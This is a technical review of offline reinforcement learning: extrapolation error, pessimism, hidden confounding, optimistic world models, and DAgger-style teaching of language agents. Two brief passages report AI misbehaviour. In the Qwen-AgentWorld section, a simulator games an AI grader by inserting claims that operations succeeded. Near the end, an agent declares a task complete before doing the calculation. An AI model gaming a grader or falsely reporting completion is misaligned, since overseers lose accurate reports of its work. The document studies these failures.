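*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such combining works in practice. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze by joining parts of imperfect records. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, behaviour cloning scored 0 in a medium-sized maze and conservative Q-learning scored 61. In a large maze, cloning scored 0 and conservative Q-learning scored 16. When the records mixed random and expert play, conservative Q-learning scored between 91 and 111 on three simulated robots, while cloning scored between 1 and 10. When all the records came from experts, cloning did about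 as well as conservative Q-learning on two of the three robots.

An ordinary value-learning algorithm without their modification scored 0 in every maze, even though it had the same records and rewards.

### Guesses about actions nobody took

The Bellman update takes the maximum over every action available in a situation, including those nobody took there. The log contains no results for these actions, so the network estimates their values from similar cases. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*.

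Suppose ten untried actions all have a true value of 0, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. The update uses that highest estimate in the target for the previous step. If the network makes similar errors there, the estimate rises by roughly another 1.5. Ten steps back, with little discounting, the estimate is about 15, although the true value is still 0.

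An agent that can act will try the overrated action, receive no reward and lower its estimate, but a passive learner can't try the action, so it never discovers the mistake. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even help an agent that can act, because they lead it to explore.

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" (Fujimoto et al., 2019) tested passive learners on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using three datasets of a million steps each. One came from an agent that added a lot of random noise to its actions, another from an agent that was learning at the same time as the passive learner, and the third from a trained expert. Each time, the passive learner did much worse than the agent that had produced the data. The one trained on the expert's data soon began choosing actions the expert didn't take, because it had overestimated their value.

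### One stream of data, two learners

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied this failure by pairing two learners. The active learner played an Atari game and trained on its own experience. The passive learner trained on the same data in the same order, but never chose a move during training. The two networks differed only in their random starting weights.

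Across 57 games, the passive learner generally failed to learn well from data that had been enough for the active learner. After 100 million steps, the two learners rated different moves as best in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 games, the passive learner greatly overestimated the value of some moves. Hidden context can't explain the gap, because the active learner chose its moves based on the same screens that the passive learner received.

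Ostrovski and colleagues then changed one part of the experiment at a time, mostly on four representative games.

| Change | Effect on the passive learner |
|---|---|
| It trains towards the active learner's targets | It stops overrating moves, but most of the gap remains |
| It starts as an exact copy of a trained player, which then generates all the data | Its play collapses in all but the easiest games |
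| It also starts as a copy, but learns to predict recorded total rewards, without a maximum | Its play still collapses |
| It makes more training updates on the same data | It gets worse |
| The active learner makes more random moves | The gap shrinks |
| It trains only its last layer and shares the rest with the active learner | The gap disappears |
| Its own play supplies 10–20% of its data | The gap shrinks substantially |
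| Its own play supplies half of its data | The gap disappears |

The third change shows that errors can ruin a policy even when the Bellman update doesn't pass them backwards. The network learned to predict the recorded rewards accurately, but it had few examples of moves that the trained player rarely made. Choosing the move with the highest estimate then favoured rare moves whose rewards the network had overestimated. Passing errors backwards makes this problem worse.

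The variety of the data matters too. In the basic experiment, the learners learned from only the latest million steps of play. Giving the passive learner a larger store of past play mostly delayed its decline. An earlier team had trained good Atari agents offline, and Ostrovski and colleagues suggest this worked because the team's data covered an entire training run of 200 million steps, and so included play at many skill levels.

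*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap on many of 31 tasks with agents that practise inside a learned simulator. The passive learner did worse when it was trained on only the later, more expert half of the active learner's data. Letting the passive learner collect its own data whenever its predictions became poor largely closed the gap, and this data made up less than 6% of the total on average.

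### Pessimism and the data it needs

The tandem experiments used Q-learning without any special protection against extrapolation error. The usual protection is *pessimism*, which means assigning low values to actions that the log says little about. Kumar and colleagues' method, *conservative Q-learning*, does this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

α × (average Q over the new policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions)

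This lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises those of recorded actions, and α sets the strength of the effect. If the learner could store a separate value for every action, minimising the full loss would give:

Q(s, a) = target − α × (π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1)

Here π(a | s) is the new policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, and β(a | s) is the share of recorded choices in that situation that were a. If the new policy would choose an action half the time but demonstrators chose it only 1% of the time, the action's value falls by 49α. If demonstrators chose an action more often than the new policy would, its value rises slightly.

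Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough α keeps the policy's estimated value in each recorded situation at or below its true value. This guarantee applies to the average over the actions the policy would take, so the method can still overrate individual actions. The proof also assumes that every action the policy might take appears in the records.

A second theorem bounds how much worse the new policy can be than the demonstrators. The bound is loose if the policy often visits situations with few records, and it tightens in proportion to the square root of the number of records. The log therefore has to cover the actions the agent will rely on and the situations they lead to, but it doesn't need a complete example of good behaviour, which is why the maze robot could succeed.

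Pessimism discourages an agent from trying an unfamiliar lever. This is sensible when mistakes are harmful, but it prevents the agent from discovering uses of a tool beyond those the demonstrators tried. An agent could still learn to experiment if the log contained experiments that led to later rewards, because the Bellman update would credit the experiments with those rewards.

### When common actions look better than they are

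Pessimism protects against misjudging actions that are rare in the log, but hidden context can make the log misleading even about common ones. Suppose a log records players pulling two levers equally often, with lever A paying out on 80% of its pulls and lever B on 60%. Two different situations could have produced this log.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How players chose | At random | They saw a light, and pulled A on green and B on red |
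| Lever A pays out | 80% of the time | 80% of the time on green, never on red |
| Lever B pays out | 60% of the time | 60% of the time on either colour |
| Payout rate for an agent that always pulls A | 80% | 40% |
| Payout rate for an agent that always pulls B | 60% | 60% |

In World 2, the light is green half the time, but the log doesn't record its colour and the agent can't see it. The agent should pull A in World 1 and B in World 2. Conservative Q-learning would choose A in both, because the log contains many pulls of each lever. With unlimited data, its theory allows a very small α, so its estimate for A, which is meant to be cautious, would be close to 80%, twice the true rate in World 2. The guarantee assumes that an action will work as well for the agent as it did for the demonstrators.

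Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, make the same argument with a pair of worlds. They use the term *delphic uncertainty* for differences between worlds that fit the log equally well. This uncertainty can remain even with unlimited data and no randomness in the results. They estimate it by training several models that assume different hidden contexts, then lower the values of actions for which the models give different estimates. They report that this helped on a simulation of sepsis treatment and on hospital records. But the method can only detect differences between the models it trains, which are a small sample of the possible worlds.

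Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plan for the worst world that fits the log. For a single decision, their lower limit on an action's value is:

P(a) × (average recorded reward after a) + (1 − P(a)) × (lowest possible reward)

P(a) is the share of demonstrators who took action a. The second part covers the cases where they chose another action, since a might have failed in all of them. For the levers, the lower limit is 40% for A and 30% for B. An agent that follows this rule pulls A and can count on a 40% payout rate, but in World 2 it would have got 60% from B.

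They tested the idea on 12 Atari games, hiding from the learner parts of the screen that the demonstrator could see. In Pong, for example, the demonstrator tended to aim for the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so a learner that can't see the opponent will overestimate how well centre shots work. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, ordinary Q-learning from the demonstrator's games averaged 0.10. The worst-case method averaged 1.04 with the same type of network and beat the demonstrator in seven games.

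This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling hidden context. Ordinary Q-learning often fails on another player's data even when nothing is hidden, as the tandem experiments showed. The worst-case method lowers the values of actions the demonstrator didn't take, which also protects against extrapolation error. Li and colleagues compared it only with versions of ordinary Q-learning. Adding conservative Q-learning to the comparison would help separate the two effects.

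A method can sometimes recover the true values by making more assumptions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses an *instrument*, a recorded factor that influences the action and affects the result only through that action. For example, a random suggestion that players sometimes followed could be an instrument. With a suitable instrument and enough coverage, the learned policy's performance approaches that of the best policy as data accumulate.

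Rewards from the agent's own actions are more informative than any of these corrections. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that can see the context when it acts but learns from expert records that omit it. Suppose the context is the color of a light, and 70% of the recorded actions are "left" and 30% are "right". The expert may have gone left on green, with the light green 70% of the time, or right on green, with the light green only 30% of the time. An imitator that guesses wrong will choose the wrong action every time.

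Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such records can be useless for imitation when the context affects only the reward and how often each context occurs may have changed. They also prove that an agent that receives rewards while acting can still learn the best policy, because it can see what reward each action brings under each colour of light. The agent can also use the same records as additional guidance.

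### Does more data solve longer tasks?

Even when the data has good coverage and nothing is hidden, offline methods can perform poorly on long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods, including a form of behaviour cloning, on up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks included moving eight cubes with a robot arm and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze.

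The researchers made the tasks easier to learn by providing exact positions instead of camera images and removing goals that might require unfamiliar behaviour. None of the four methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. With more data, performance often levelled off well below 100%. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, helped on some tasks but wasn't enough to master them. The methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripted demonstrators, which suggests that the data were adequate.

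Park and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the learner must pass values backwards. They tested this on a combination lock with up to 4,096 positions. At each position, one of two buttons moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The records covered both buttons evenly, so the agent didn't have to guess about untried actions. Small errors in fitting each target still accumulated, making the estimates less accurate further from the end of the lock.

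One remedy is to add up the recorded rewards over n steps before using an estimate:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max over a′ of Q(sₙ, a′)

Here sₙ is the situation after those n steps. With n = 64, carrying a value from one end of a 4,096-step chain to the other takes only 64 updates. On the lock, the n-step version had much smaller errors in its values than the one-step version, although both matched their immediate targets about equally well. Changing the network's size or learning rate helped the one-step version little or not at all.

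The policy can also become too complicated to learn when the goal is far away. Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, generates several intermediate goals, selects the one with the highest estimated value and uses a cloned policy to reach it. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered them all. Using longer stretches of recorded behaviour also requires assuming that the demonstrators acted nearly optimally within each stretch, so the learner is less free to combine the best individual actions.

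*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces the one-step update in a pessimistic method with one that uses many recorded steps. This keeps the learned values closer to those of the demonstrators' policy, which reduces excessive pessimism. The method outperformed one-step methods on D4RL, the set of robot tasks that Kumar and colleagues used.

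### Training language agents from logs

A log of another model's actions has an advantage over a log of human behaviour if it contains everything that model saw, because no hidden context could then have influenced the actions. People using a browser may act on information that the log doesn't record.

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two common ways to learn values from recorded conversations. The *Monte Carlo* method trains the model to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. This avoids basing estimates on later estimates, but it assumes that the recorded agent will make all the later moves, which is the assumption behind predictor-policy incoherence. *Implicit Language Q-Learning* updates earlier values using estimates of later ones, but it replaces the maximum over all actions with an estimate based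 on the better recorded ones. Both methods then make actions with higher estimated values more likely.

Real logs often lack rewards, and sometimes even a description of what the user wanted. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains tool-using agents from one batch of such logs. A model reads each record and writes an instruction that fits what actually happened. Each action gets credit based on how much it reveals about that instruction, and training gives more weight to actions with more credit. The paper reports that this extracts useful training material from records that ordinary filtering would discard. But the credit measures association, so an action could score highly because it signals the demonstrator's intention, even if it didn't help achieve it.

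Other methods let the model choose new actions in recorded situations. *SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each recorded task into separate decisions. For each decision, a student model reads the recorded history, writes its own next response and learns from a teacher's probabilities, with extra guidance on which steps were better than others. The student never has to run the environment. The method improved performance on household tasks, shopping and question answering with search, and each training step was at least 4.7 times as fast as in distillation with a live environment.

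*COBALT* (2026) adds a small amount of interaction for programming tasks. The model reads a recorded series of attempts, writes one new program and immediately receives a reward for it. Training then moves on to another record instead of continuing from the new program. This avoids generating whole sequences of attempts, but the earlier attempts still come from the log, as do the histories in SAPD. In both methods, the model's new action never becomes part of the history for its next decision, so the model gets no direct practice in interpreting the results of what it has just done.

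## Do learned world models respond to actions or assume success?

A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts what follows from a given action. It could let an agent practice without a live environment. The agent can try several actions in the model and carry out the one with the best predicted result, or train by reinforcement learning on simulated attempts. Both uses require the model to predict the consequences of the agent's actions instead of what a demonstrator would do.

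Predicting the future isn't enough by itself. Some robot systems first predict a video of what will happen and then work out which action leads there. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that if both parts fit the demonstrations perfectly, such a system chooses actions exactly as behaviour cloning would:

Σ_y P(y | h) P(a | h, y) = P(a | h)

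The system predicts futures that demonstrators would have brought about, so it reproduces the demonstrators' actions. To choose better actions, an agent has to compare P(y | h, do(a)) for different actions a, where h is the history and y is the future.

This comparison is difficult when a model is trained on records of competent people. In the game with two boxes, a model trained on an informed expert's choices predicts a prize whichever box the agent opens. A robot model trained on good grasps may predict that a cup will rise whenever the gripper closes near it. If it does, planning with the model will rate good and bad grasps the same, and reinforcement learning inside the model will reward both.

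Hidden context causes the error in the box game, but a lack of variety in the demonstrator's actions can cause it too. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can then ignore the action, learn only how each situation usually turns out, and still fit the records as well as a model that uses the action.

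### Predicted success for actions that should fail

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, use the term *optimism bias* for a world model's tendency to predict success when an action should fail. They start with an action sequence that works and alter it in one of six ways, such as weakening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. The model then predicts a video from the original starting image. Optimism bias is the share of these videos that show success:

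OB = P(predicted video shows success | the action fails in reality)

Their score, *failure preservation*, is 100% minus this share. AI models judge the videos. On held-out examples, these judges agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time. The table shows seven of the 12 configurations tested in May 2026.

| World model | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Failure preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|
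| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14 | 48.7 |
| The same, after training on one robot's demonstrations | 92 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18 | 12.8 |
| The same, after training on one robot's demonstrations | 92 | 12.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100 | 35.9 |
| Happy Horse | 96 | 56.4 |
| Wan 2.1 | 58 | 87.2 |

Training on mostly successful demonstrations made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at ordinary tasks but worse at predicting failures. The larger model was no better at predicting failures, with or without this training. Wan 2.1's high score doesn't make it a good simulator, because a model will rarely show a false success if it rarely shows anything recognisable as success. In a pilot study, people judged only 6.9% of Wan 2.1's videos physically plausible.

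The scores are rough, since nearly all are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 tests per model. Yang and colleagues also infer from basic physics that an altered action fails. But when Xu and colleagues tried the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, at strengths from mild to severe, 71% of the attempts in their main test set still succeeded. So some of the predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic may be correct.

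### Repairing a model with altered actions

Xu and colleagues examined four released robot models in October 2026. Three were versions of Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and a value for how well the task will go. The fourth, Ctrl-World, predicts video. On one set of simulated tasks, Cosmos Policy gave failing actions an average value of 0.601 and successful ones 0.603. It rated 79% of the failures above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for predicting success. In another version, freezing the robot's movements or running them backwards changed the predicted value by less than 0.01.

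A model that rarely rates failures highly can still have the same problem. On a different set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures above 0.5, but it also rated nearly every success below 0.5. Xu and colleagues therefore use the term *failure insensitivity* for predictions that don't distinguish successful actions from failing ones, whether the ratings are high or low.

Their repair method, CureWM, starts from successful demonstrations. A program keeps the first part of each action sequence and alters the rest by varying amounts. The researchers run the altered sequence on a robot or in a simulator and label it with the actual result. They then fine-tune the model on these attempts and its original data, without changing its design or training objective.

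On the first set of simulated tasks, this cut the share of failed attempts that the model rated above 0.5 from 80% to 30%, although the average over four training runs was 38%. The model ranked a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one 74% of the time, up from 50%. But it wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%.

Xu and colleagues trained two copies of Ctrl-World to predict a physical arm moving a cup, one on 31 successful demonstrations and the other on the same demonstrations plus 90 failed and 24 successful altered attempts. They counted a prediction as success-like if an image encoder placed it closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. Over two evaluations with 15 failing sequences each, success-like predictions fell from 27 of 30 (90%) with the first copy to 10 of 30 (33%) with the second.

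Three people also judged videos from the first evaluation without knowing which model had made them. They saw success in 8 of 15 videos from the model before this last round of training, where the encoder had counted 13, and in none from the repaired model, where the encoder had counted 6. The encoder therefore overstates the models' optimism, but the repair did reduce it. The cup repair did little to improve predictions about picking up a cube.

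### Why ordinary failures taught the model less

A robot's own mistakes are easier to collect than altered demonstrations. To compare the two, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures from a robot policy and another on 140 failures from altered actions. They matched the number of failures per task, the length of training and the other data, which included 580 successful altered attempts.

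| Added failures | Average value, failing actions | Average value, successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data only) | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 ordinary failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 failures from altered actions | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Ordinary failures lowered the values of both kinds of action. Altered actions mainly lowered the values of those that failed.

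A simplified version of the training problem explains the advantage. Suppose the records contain two actions from the same situation, one that succeeded and one that failed. A model that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. The best it can do is 1/2, for a total logarithmic loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. If the model uses the action and its log odds of success differ by Δ between the two, the loss can fall to

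2 ln(1 + e^(−Δ/2))

which is about 0.25 for Δ = 4. Training therefore pushes the model to use the action. An ordinary failure provides a weaker push, because the model can often associate the failure with the situation instead. About half of the 140 ordinary failures had a recorded success from the same starting point, but the actions differed from the first step, so the robot soon reached different situations.

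The comparison doesn't prove that the shared beginnings made the difference, because the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. The test also favoured CureWM because it used the same six kinds of alteration as the model's training data. When the researchers left out one kind at a time from training, the model improved on some of the omitted kinds but not on others.

Better predictions hardly changed the robots' success rates on the simulated tasks. In a kitchen simulator, early training on altered grasps reduced successful drawer openings from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so failed attempts can also teach it to act badly. When the failed actions themselves were left out of training, it opened the drawer 20 times.

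### Learning from simulated failures

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tried training on a larger set of mistakes in *Beyond the Happy Path* (November 2026). They generated about 62,000 simulated attempts by shifting, rotating or mistiming successful grasps, and recorded exactly how each object moved. Before this training, none of the five models they tested predicted object positions much better than a baseline that repeats the first frame, as if nothing moves. The best model had 10.4% less error than this baseline, and two models had more error than it did.

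Training reduced the error of one model, Cosmos3 Nano, by 28.2%. The researchers also gave it pairs of different actions from the same starting image and measured how well it predicted the difference between the results. Its error on this test fell by 43.3%. The original model had done worse on it than the copied frame, which predicts no difference. Most of the gain came from the new data, and two additional training objectives contributed a little.

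Replacing half of a success-only training set with failed grasps in which the gripper was closed reduced the model's error on such grasps from 12.8 to 10.5 pixels. But the error for objects held securely rose slightly, from 7.1 to 7.3 pixels. Training also improved predictions of real videos, although every training example was simulated. Zhao and colleagues leave the effect on robot control for later work.

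*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on altered actions without carrying them out, rewarding it for videos that match the commanded movement and look physically plausible. This takes less work than carrying out the actions, but a plausible video can still show the wrong outcome, and there is no recorded result to correct it.

Even a repaired model can become outdated, because a policy that trains inside it starts to make different mistakes. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on successes and near misses, improves a robot policy inside it, and then adds the new policy's real attempts to the world model's data. The first round raised success rates on two physical tasks by 23 and 13 percentage points, and a second round added another 13 points to each.

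### An agent trained on recorded Minecraft play

The strongest evidence for learned simulators comes from Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing it (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The researchers used 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions, to train a world model to predict the video from earlier frames and actions. They then added a policy cloned from the contractors' play and a model of the rewards, which they derived from events in the recordings. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model.

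An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on the pretrained model Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. An earlier Dreamer agent, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had also found diamonds, but it learned by acting in the game over 100 million steps.

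Two design choices protect Dreamer 4's world model against predicting success regardless of what the agent does. Half of the training sequences showed a player completing a task. Hafner and colleagues used these to train the policy, but trained the world model's predictions only on the other half, which they sampled evenly from all play. They also did not give the world model the agent's current task. Players in the sequences selected for "mine iron" always get iron, so a model given this label could learn to predict iron whatever the agent did.

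The resulting model responds to unusual actions fairly well. A person who tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, completed 14. Only five were possible in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures that nobody had built after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 also learned the effects of actions from few examples. When the researchers supplied actions for only one of the game's three worlds, the model achieved 76% of the possible gain in image accuracy in the other two, where it had been trained only on video.

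The Minecraft model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause. Minecraft may also be an easier case than robotics, because ordinary play probably includes many failed attempts that people recording robot demonstrations would discard.

### Simulating tools in text

A world model for language agents predicts text, such as the output of a command or the results of a search. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained two such models on more than 10 million records of agents using terminals, search engines, phones and other software. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100 for matching real responses, slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.3. It scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on search, though that was the highest search score of any model tested. Search results depend on a changing web that the model has no access to,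 whereas a program's output depends largely on files it has already read.

An agent trained on simulated searches scored 50.3 on a test of collecting facts from the real web. An agent trained with a live search engine scored 45.6, and the score before either kind of training was 34.0. But the Qwen Team deliberately made the simulated searches harder by inventing fictional worlds and having the simulator show only part of each answer in its search results, so the agent learned to open the pages.

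On one test of multi-step tool use, training in a simulator without added guidance lowered an agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5. When the simulator received a description of the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions, and instructions to introduce errors, the score rose to 36.1. The experiment doesn't show which addition helped more.

Reinforcement learning can also make these models optimistic, independently of their records. When another AI model graded the predictions of the Qwen Team's simulator during this training, the simulator learned to raise its grade by adding statements that an operation had succeeded. The team countered this partly with programs that check whether a prediction is correct.

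### Missing failures or hidden causes?

Hidden context can make a model optimistic even when the records include failures. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1 point, hugging the grizzly loses half a point, and running away earns nothing. The model predicts the reward from the planned actions alone, with no information about which bear appears.

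Suppose 90% of the recorded hugs involved teddies. The model then predicts that a hug will earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 points, but an agent that decides to hug before seeing the bear will average only 0.25. If staying at home earns 0.6, an agent that relies on the model will wrongly go into the forest.

Rezende and colleagues correct this by giving the model a variable that carries all of the hidden information's influence on the action, such as the agent's internal signal for which bear it saw. The model then averages over that variable, as the do(a) formula for the two boxes averages over the prize's location. This is practical when the recorded agent is a program whose internal signals the researchers can save, but human demonstrators leave no record of such signals.

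Luck can also make a model optimistic, as it does in return-conditioning. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses separate models for the driver and the world in simulated driving, then searches for plans that work in several possible futures.

For the robot models, missing actions are probably a larger problem than hidden knowledge. Hidden knowledge can make an action look good only if demonstrators sometimes took it, and they presumably never ran their movements backwards. A simple shortage of failures doesn't explain the models' insensitivity to actions either. The original data for Xu and colleagues' main simulated tests already included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records, and repeating the failures more often left optimism at 78%. The data lacked examples of different actions in the same situation.

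Hidden causes could matter more for small errors. People may grip an object loosely when they can feel that it is light, and a model that sees only images could learn that loose grips are safe. Altered actions would correct this too, because a program chooses them without knowing the weight, so we can't tell from CureWM's success which of the two causes was responsible. A direct test would compare demonstrations from people who knew each object's weight with demonstrations from people who didn't, keeping the mix of grips and failures the same.

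As with the two levers, the same log can be consistent with several environments that call for different actions. Yu constructs a set of environments in which any method that learns only from the log must choose badly in at least one, but a method that can run a single informative trial can choose correctly in all of them.

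## Proposed fixes and what each one requires

Most fixes for the failures described so far require either an expert who responds while the model acts or an environment where the model can try actions and see the results. A log provides neither, so fixes that use only the log have to rely on assumptions about what it leaves out.

### An expert who responds while the model acts

The classic remedy for covariate shift is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

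1. The expert performs the task, and a model learns to predict the expert's actions.
2. The model performs the task while a program records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert names the action they would take in each of those situations.
4. The researchers add these answers to the data and train a new model on everything collected so far.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the model that does best in validation.

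The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, because a poorly trained model may reach situations that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues prove that at least one of the resulting models satisfies

cost(model) ≤ cost(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here T is the number of steps, each of which costs at most 1, and ε is the error rate of the best single policy over all the situations collected. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For plain cloning, the bound on the extra cost is T²ε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the expert encounters. If T is 1,000 and both error rates are 0.0001, the bound for cloning is 100. With u = 5, DAgger's bound is only 0.5 plus the constant.

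This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its policy must be accurate in a wider range of situations and may have a larger ε. If mistakes are permanent, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The proof also assumes that the training problem is convex, which isn't true for neural networks.

*Counterfactual teaching*, the remedy for self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues propose, follows a similar procedure. At the start of each training episode, the expert learns the hidden context but the model doesn't. At every step, the model predicts the expert's action and then samples an action of its own. The environment responds to the model's action, and both the action and the response enter the model's history. The expert names the ideal action ā, and training reduces the loss

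−log P(ā | history)

Training penalises the model only for giving a low probability to the expert's action, not for the action the model itself took. For the environment's responses, the training targets are the actual responses.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 of the five-arm slot machine and gets nothing. Because it chose without knowing the best arm, arm 3 is the best in only 8% of the training episodes that begin this way, and the expert names it 14% of the time. In the logs, an expert who pulled arm 3 and got nothing pulls it again 27% of the time. Although the two histories look identical, counterfactual teaching trains the model towards 14%, which is correct for its own pulls.

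In DAgger's setting, a model that predicts the expert perfectly no longer needs the expert, because the right action depends only on what the model can observe. When some context is hidden, the right prediction also depends on who chose the earlier actions, so a model that fits the logs perfectly will still predict 27%.

DAgger can also correct self-delusion if the model remembers its history and the expert knows the hidden context. But DAgger keeps the expert's runs in its data, and these pull the prediction towards 27% until the model's runs outnumber them.

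Another limitation is that an informed expert never needs to look for information. Suppose a note in the room states which box contains the prize. An expert who already knows opens the right box without reading the note, so reading it is never the ideal action. A model trained by counterfactual teaching will also ignore the note, and its first choice will be right only half the time.

### Larger models as teachers

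For language agents, the expert is usually a larger model that can answer many thousands of questions. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to repair software, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. Whichever model acted, the student learned to predict what the teacher would have done.

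The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Reinforcement learning had no teacher and used only 293 training tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well it could perform.

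Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's predictions diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is good evidence of covariate shift, since further training on the teacher's runs made the student less like the teacher in the situations the student reached.

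On-policy distillation, which Reflection used for Beam, addresses the same problem, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains. But the student must produce whole attempts by itself, and a weak student soon goes wrong, so the teacher often has to advise on situations with little chance of success. After about 3,000 training samples, Li and colleagues' distilled student solved 13% of a 100-task subset, compared with 20% for the DAgger student. Distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities, whereas DAgger needs only the teacher's written answers.

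*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that distillation works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training didn't cover. It isn't enough for the teacher to score higher than the student.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a simpler handover in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. The student started each task and an expert model took over at a random turn, up to the thirtieth. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug, which the expert then found and fixed. Because the expert continued to the end of the task, the researchers could test the final code, which a teacher's isolated suggestions don't allow. They trained only on the expert's turns from runs that passed the tests. Models with 7 and 32 billion parameters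 solved 14% and 13% more tasks, respectively, than with ordinary cloning.

These experiments address covariate shift but don't test self-delusion. The teachers had the same history as the students, and Lauffer and colleagues didn't tell their expert that another model had written the first part. A teacher that mistakes a student's guess for an informed choice will train the student to make the same mistake. Counterfactual teaching avoids this because the expert has access to the hidden context and doesn't have to infer it from the student's actions.

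Training a model to match a teacher that has been told the answer can do more harm when the model is an agent than when it solves mathematical problems. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate simulated apps by writing code. The teacher was a copy of the agent with a hint about the task. Learning to match the teacher lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 12.3 to 5.3, while reinforcement learning raised the score to 25.6. The students had learned to act as decisively as the teacher without having the facts that justified its decisiveness. One agent called the wrong function, declared the task complete before calculating anything, and submitted a variable with no value.

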